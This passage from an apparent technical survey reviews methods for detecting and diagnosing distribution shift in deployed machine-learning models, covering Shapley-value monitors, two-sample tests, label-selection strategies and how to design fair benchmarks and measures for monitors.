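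2. The subsystem view contains the pipeline's intermediate steps, along with conditions such as the rate of parsing errors and the age of the data. A jump in parsing errors would explain the fall in activity and end the search.
3. The environment view contains outside influences. If the pipeline seems sound, a service outage may explain why customers really were less active.

At each view, a statistical method compares every variable with its direct causes. If activity has changed only as much as the customers' ages would predict, the source is the mix of customers. If it has changed more, something else has altered activity itself. When no known outside influence explains the change, the map does not identify the cause, which could be an undetected fault or an influence that nobody included.

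The paper proposes the maps but contains no experiments. They would require a record of each case's path from raw data to final decision, and tracing individual rows this way remains an open problem. The maps also explain only changes in data, not in accuracy, unless the engineers add true labels.

The replay method described earlier tests a narrower version of this idea, using only the records for particular faults. Leest and colleagues introduced four faults at once. For every dataset and score, the method's estimates of the gain from a repair were more accurate than assuming no gain, even when it had information only about the fault being repaired.

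### Monitoring the explanations

Some commercial monitoring tools track ordinary Shapley values over time and treat a change as a warning. This requires no labels, pairing or map of the system. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) computes these values for held-out reference cases and new cases, then trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the paper concludes that the model is using its inputs as before.

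Testing Shapley values has two advantages over testing the inputs one at a time. An input that the model ignores always has a Shapley value of zero, so a change in it causes no alarm. Shapley values can also reveal a change in how inputs relate to each other. In one experiment, two inputs became slightly correlated while their individual distributions stayed the same. KS tests on the inputs detected no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but the same tests on their Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

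A change in the explanations does not imply a loss of accuracy, however. Suppose a model correctly predicts a label by adding two inputs, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. If the inputs swap ranges, their Shapley values change completely, but the distribution of predictions stays the same. The accuracy also stays the same as long as the label is still the sum of the inputs. This monitor also cannot distinguish a faulty sensor from a new population. In the running example of a model that predicts whatever its sensor reads, the Shapley value of a reading is the reading minus its old average, so a sensor offset of 1 and a real rise of 1 change it by the same amount. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) addresses loss of performance separately, with a second model that predicts the first one's uncertainty.

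Explanations can also stay the same while accuracy falls. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) added noise to synthetic data, which lowered a random forest's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.85. Its five most important inputs, ranked by average Shapley value, stayed the same, in the same order. A ranking is a coarse summary, and the classifier of Mougan and colleagues might have detected a change in the underlying Shapley values.

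In another test, on criminal records, Zafar and colleagues perturbed the age and race inputs of a model that predicts reoffending. The model's false-positive rate rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the other, while the Shapley values stayed largely stable. They propose combining several monitors and raising an alert if any of them detects a shift. This combined monitor raised an alert in all 22 tests, including some where AUROC barely changed. Every test contained a shift, so how often it raises false alerts is unknown.

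An explanation can also go out of date when engineers replace the model. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) found, using card-fraud data with covariate shift, that explanations with a stable structure did not necessarily remain faithful to the model's decisions.

When a population changes, the frequencies of different groups may explain the effect on a model better than movements of individual cases. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees to find groups, such as employed people who earn under $50,000, and computes how much the change in each group's frequency has altered a model's average prediction. The paper compares this with a method that, like XPE, combines optimal transport with Shapley values. Across 250 differences between US states and years, the median correlation between the contributions a method calculated and the effects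 of making the corresponding changes was 0.998 for groups and 0.755 for optimal transport. The comparison is not entirely even, because the test reweighted cases for the group method but replaced input values for the other. Both methods explain a change in predictions, so a bank could learn why its model now approves more loans, but not whether the extra approvals are mistakes.

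## Comparing monitoring methods across kinds of shift

Decker and colleagues tested XPE on sensor faults, selection bias and missing values, so their study might seem to show which of the three is hardest to trace. But they tested each cause on a different type of data and measured success differently each time:

| Cause | Data | Model | Measure of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware faults | Images | LeNet | Correlation between blame and damage across groups of pixels in one image |
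| Selection | Speech | AlexNet, a larger image network | Share of the blame that falls in the pitch range of human voices |
| Missing values | Tables | Boosted trees and a neural network | Correlation between blame and damage across cases, for one column |

XPE's correlations were mostly above 0.5 on images and mostly below 0.1 on tables. The speech score doesn't measure damage. The gap between images and tables may arise because missing values are harder to trace than camera faults, because tables are harder than images, or because the correlation used for tables is a stricter measure. It compares 500 different cases, while the one used for images compares parts of a single image. To separate these explanations, someone would have to add noise to a table and delete values from images, then score both experiments the same way.

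### Detection rates by kind of shift

Comparisons of two-sample tests come closer to this, because they apply many shifts to the same data. In an early comparison, Rabanser and colleagues simulated ten kinds of shift on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. For most kinds, they altered 10%, 50% or all of the images and repeated the test on five random splits. The table gives detection rates, with 1,000 new images and a 5% threshold, for the two best approaches: an output test and MMD on features from an untrained neural network.

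| Simulated shift | Output test | MMD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slight noise | 10% | 7% |
| Heavy noise | 87% | 100% |
| Small changes designed to fool the model | 83% | 40% |
| Fewer images of one class | 40% | 30% |
| Moderate rotation, movement and zoom | 90% | 70% |
| The same, with fewer images of one class | 100% | 87% |

Averaged over all the shifts, the output test had a detection rate of 70% and MMD had 61%, but MMD was better on heavy noise. Most of these figures apparently come from about 30 runs, so the difference on heavy noise amounts to four runs. The combination in the last row was easier to detect than either part alone, but the rows are not perfectly matched because the combination always altered half of the images. A detection rate also doesn't measure whether a monitor can tell that two things have changed.

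Rabanser and colleagues used only images. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, ran a similar comparison on 21 tabular datasets with ten simulated shifts, including several forms of selection. They compared output tests, KS tests on each input, and a classifier that tells old cases from new ones. They also combined the output and input tests into one. These are some of the detection rates with 1,000 cases:

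| Simulated shift | Output test | Input tests | Classifier | Combined test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer cases of the most common class | 23% | 11% | 0% | 34% |
| Slight noise | 74% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Selection of cases near the average | 4% | 20% | 10% | 34% |
| Selection of cases near the rarest class | 44% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average over all ten shifts | 48% | 67% | 64% | 75% |

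The output test had the worst average, but it was the best single test when one class became rarer, a change the classifier never detected.

These rates are hard to compare with those of Rabanser and colleagues. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt averaged the p-values from five runs and counted a detection if the average was below the threshold. One high p-value can therefore prevent a detection even when the other four are low. If nothing has changed and the runs are independent, the average falls below 0.05 in about one of every 120,000 sets of five runs. A deployed monitor gets one p-value per batch, so it would raise false alarms far more often at the same threshold.

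The combined test also used a threshold fitted to each dataset, while the single tests in the table used the usual one. For data with two classes, the usual threshold for each output test is 0.025, but the fitted threshold, chosen to give 5% false alarms, averaged 0.089. Fitting the threshold improved the output test's average rank on all ten shifts, so some of the combined test's lead probably comes from its threshold.

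Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt also report an overall accuracy, which counts correct decisions with and without a shift. Each dataset contributed ten shifts and one unchanged case, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would be right in ten of eleven cases, or 91%, which is higher than the combined test's best score of 83%.

None of the ten shifts altered which values were missing, and the researchers left combinations of shifts for later work.

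### Unequal amounts of data, labels and time

The classifier trained to tell old images from new ones did badly on small samples in the comparison by Rabanser and colleagues. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared three tests on 130,486 retinal images, and there the classifier did best. When trained on 500 images from each distribution and tested on 500 more, it always detected a change in image quality or in how many patients had other eye diseases. It was also the only test to detect a change in patients' sex, but it needed 30,000 training images from each distribution to do so 79% of the time.

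An output test requires no such training, so it used 500 deployment images when the classifier used 1,000 or, for shifts in sex, 30,500. This difference may not matter to a hospital with plenty of images, but it matters to one that wants to detect a shift within a week. Counting the training images as part of the sample would make the comparison fairer.

The study also shows that ease of detection has little to do with damage. The monitored model grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in five stages. Its accuracy was 87% overall, 85% for men and 84% for patients with other eye diseases. Accuracy would therefore fall by about 2 points if the clinic began to see only men, and by about 3 if it saw only patients with other eye diseases. Yet the shift to only men took about 60 times as many training images to detect. The choice of accuracy measure also matters. The model caught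 66% of the cases that needed referral in both men and women. It caught 82% in patients with other eye diseases and 58% in the rest, so a shift toward patients with other eye diseases could lower grading accuracy but mean fewer missed referrals.

Koch and colleagues simulated poorer image quality by selecting lower-quality images from the collection. This changes which patients are in the sample as well as the image quality, so it doesn't test a recording fault alone.

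When labels are available, a fair comparison gives every method the same number of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, tested 15 ways to choose 50 to 200 cases for labelling. Their data included digits, film reviews, Android apps and pictures from a driving simulator, with five types of shift. Choosing cases at random gave the best accuracy estimates on classification tasks, with an average error of 1.97 percentage points. In theory, labelling 100 random cases for a model with 90% accuracy gives a similar expected error of about 2.4 points, whatever caused the shift.

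On the same tasks, the best method for finding errors was the worst for estimating accuracy. It selects inputs unlike the training data, and the model was wrong on 105 of an average of 125 selected cases. Accuracy on those cases was therefore far below overall accuracy, and the estimates were off by 73 points.

DeepEST, a method designed partly for estimating accuracy, was off by about 23 points. This figure may overstate its error, because Zhang and colleagues used the plain accuracy on the selected cases as the estimate. DeepEST deliberately selects likely errors, so its estimate has to weight the cases to correct for this.

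They found that the ranking of the 15 methods hardly depended on the type of shift. The same may not be true of monitors that don't use labels, because their assumptions hold for only some causes of shift.

Methods also differ in how much time they need. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compared detectors from three open-source libraries for use on drones. They trained models to recognise scenes in one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others. A small network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on one of these. Detectors that compare a window of 16, 32 or 64 images with the reference data generally improved as the window grew. One test was reliable with 16 images, while others needed more. The same KS test ran faster in one library than in another.

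Detectors that check each image separately took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds. But at a threshold that catches 95% of shifted images, they would also flag 83% to 88% of familiar ones.

The measured times exclude the wait for a window to fill, which depends on the application. A drone that analyses one image a second needs 64 seconds to fill the largest window, so the wait could matter much more than the computation. The window detectors' scores also cover only shifted windows and leave out false alarms. As Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge, two collections of photographs can differ in several ways at once, so a high score can't be attributed to a particular cause.

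### What practitioners monitor

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 academic studies and 36 items of "grey literature", such as company blogs, tool documentation and unpublished papers. Changes in the input data made up 26% of the monitored items in the grey literature and 18% in the academic studies. Model performance was also commonly monitored in both. The grey literature mentioned two reasons for monitoring more often than the academic studies did: falling performance (28% against 13%) and a shortage of labels (8% against 3%). Evaluating monitoring methods was a main goal of only two of the 136 works, both academic.

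The counts show what people write about, which may differ from what they run, and unpublished academic papers are the largest group in the grey literature. Still, the figures suggest that many teams worry about performance but monitor the inputs instead.

Monitoring the inputs can fail completely. In a simulation described in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no input monitor gave a reliable signal. With 22 inputs tested at each step, the monitors occasionally raised alerts even before anything had changed. A benchmark that ignored when alerts occurred could count these as detections.

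### A design that separates the causes

To learn whether a method's weakness lies in the cause or in the data, researchers can apply every cause to every dataset:

| | Images | Speech | Tables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor fault | Blur or dirt on the lens | Hum from the microphone | Offset in one column |
| Selection | Mostly older patients | Only men | Mostly older customers |
| Missing values | Lost blocks of pixels | Gaps in the recording | Lost values in one column |

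A method that does badly across the whole bottom row probably has trouble with missing values, and one that does badly down the right-hand column probably has trouble with tabular data. Reading the grid this way works only if all nine cells use the same measure.

The comparison also depends on how the severity of the faults is matched. In the running example of a model that predicts whatever its sensor reads, an offset of 1 and noise of variance 1 both raise the squared error by 1, but their KS statistics are 0.38 and 0.08. A KS test therefore looks much better at detecting offsets than noise when the faults are matched by the error they add. Reducing the offset to about 0.21 makes the KS statistics equal, so the test looks equally good at detecting both faults, but the offset then raises the squared error by only 0.04, less than a twentieth of what the noise adds. A benchmark should therefore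 include one set of faults matched by lost accuracy and another matched by how far the inputs have moved. Some population changes don't reduce accuracy at any size, so they can appear only in the second set.

Those changes can serve as the harmless shifts that a benchmark needs alongside unchanged batches. Suppose that 75 of 100 weekly batches are unchanged, 20 contain a harmless shift and 5 a harmful one. A monitor raises an alarm on 5% of the unchanged batches, 80% of the harmless shifts and 90% of the harmful ones. It would raise about 24 alarms, fewer than one in five of them for a harmful shift. Without harmless shifts, the benchmark would not include 16 of the roughly 20 unnecessary alarms.

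Real incidents can also combine causes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* tests this with loan data. Two of its scenarios add the same noise to applicants' income and debts, and one also flips 2% to 20% of the default labels. Every label-free measure was identical in both scenarios in all ten periods, because none had access to the labels. Such pairs show how much damage a label-free monitor can miss. They also check the benchmark, since any difference between a monitor's scores in the two scenarios would mean that labels had leaked into it. Other mixtures should include changes whose effects on accuracy partly cancel. This apparently happened in the churn data of Leest and colleagues, where assuming no change then looked like a good method.

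All the methods should have the same false-alarm rate, number of deployment cases and number of labels. Matching the false-alarm rate may require different thresholds, as it did for the tabular datasets. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), detectors performed significantly better when tuned than with their default settings, so researchers who tune only their own method may be measuring the effect of the tuning. The framework uses leave-one-group-out validation, in which researchers choose the settings on all but one group of data and test on the remaining group.

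Some methods also receive information that others don't, such as the make of scanner, a missingness indicator or, for the replay method, a log of failed joins. This advantage is fair if the same information will be available in deployment. The results should list what each method received and, where possible, its score with and without the extra information.

Simulated faults have known causes, and researchers can repeat them at will, but they tend to be simpler than real faults. Real faults can have known causes too. When a company repairs a join, it can reprocess the stored source data to get both the faulty and the correct value for every affected row. A factory can run an old sensor beside its replacement for a month. Either method would provide pairs of faulty and correct values from a real fault, and researchers could hide the labels from the monitors until scoring.

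### A measure for each task

Monitors serve different purposes. Dolin and colleagues propose one statistical test for a change in the data and another for a fall in performance beyond a set tolerance. A method could pass one test and fail the other. Monitoring tasks other than these two need further measures.

| Task | Main measure | A useless method that could score well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raising alarms | Detection rate and delay at a fixed false-alarm rate | One that always raises an alarm, if nobody counts false alarms |
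| Estimating accuracy | Absolute difference from the true accuracy | One that assumes no change, if most shifts are harmless |
| Diagnosis | Share of cases with the correct cause, for each cause | One that always names the most common cause |
| Attribution | Accuracy regained after repairing the inputs it blames | One that blames every input, if repairs cost nothing |

Industrial quality control usually limits false alarms first and then minimises delay, and *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends the same approach for hospital models. Delay should include the time to collect a window of cases and any labels. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* assumes 300 cases a day and 500 per step, so waiting a week for labels delays an alarm by about four steps.

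Average delay alone is misleading because it usually leaves out the faults a monitor never detects. A monitor that catches one fault in five within a day looks faster than one that catches every fault within three days. The share of faults detected within a set time avoids this problem.

For accuracy estimates, the sign of the error matters as well as its size. An estimate that is 5 points too high may leave a failing model in use, while one that is 5 points too low leads to an unnecessary check. The absolute error is the same in both cases, so researchers should also report how often a method overestimates.

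A diagnosis is useful if it leads to the right remedy. The procedure of Roschewitz and colleagues classifies both a new scanner and new patients as covariate shift, so it could score well at identifying the shift but badly at identifying its cause. A fair test would also let a method return "unknown", since a wrong diagnosis can lead engineers to repair a working sensor.

Engineers use attribution to decide what to repair, so an attribution method can be scored by how much accuracy its suggested repair restores. Correlation with the damage is convenient but measures this less directly. Suppose a fault lowers accuracy by 10 points, repairing the input that a method ranks first restores 6, and the best possible single repair would restore 8. The method scores 6/8, or 75%. Unlike the three measures at the start of this section, this score has a clear meaning for images, speech and tables. It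 does not suit a population change, where there is nothing to repair and the model may need retraining.

### When the best average is the wrong choice

All the figures in the following table are invented. They are average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method (invented) | Sensor faults | Selection | Missing values | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
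| A | 2 | 2 | 11 | 5.0 | 11 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.0 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 7 | 6.0 | 8 |

Method A has the best average but is the worst choice for missing values, so a hospital whose laboratory results are often missing should choose B. B and C have the same average, although C is much better on selection and B on the other two causes. A real example comes from Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt's tabular comparison, where the classifier that detected 64% of shifts on average detected none of those in which the most common class became rarer.

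An average over a benchmark also depends on what the researchers chose to include. If they added three more kinds of sensor fault on which A had an error of 2, A's average would fall to 3.5 even though the method hadn't improved. Separate results for each cause don't change in this way, and readers can combine them as they wish.

The worst case is the safer guide when nobody knows which fault will come next, or when one bad estimate could do serious harm. However, adding more causes can only make the worst case worse, so methods can be compared this way only if they were tested on the same causes. If each result comes from only a few runs, the worst one may partly be due to bad luck. A single extreme fault, such as a camera that sends only black frames, can also make all the methods look equally bad.

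An average is the better guide when the mix of faults is known and different kinds of error are about equally harmful. Suppose 60% of a factory's recorded incidents are sensor faults, 30% are changes in which products reach the model, and 10% are missing values. The expected error is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.9 points for A, 6.2 for B and 6.4 for C. A is the best choice, and picking B for its better worst case would more than double the expected error. If sensor faults and product changes are equally common, A remains better than B until missing values make up about 43% of incidents.

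However, the factory's records may not give the true mix, because they contain only the faults someone noticed. A pipeline that stores missing values as zeros can run for months before anyone notices. Missing values could therefore be much more common than the recorded 10%, and A does worst on them.
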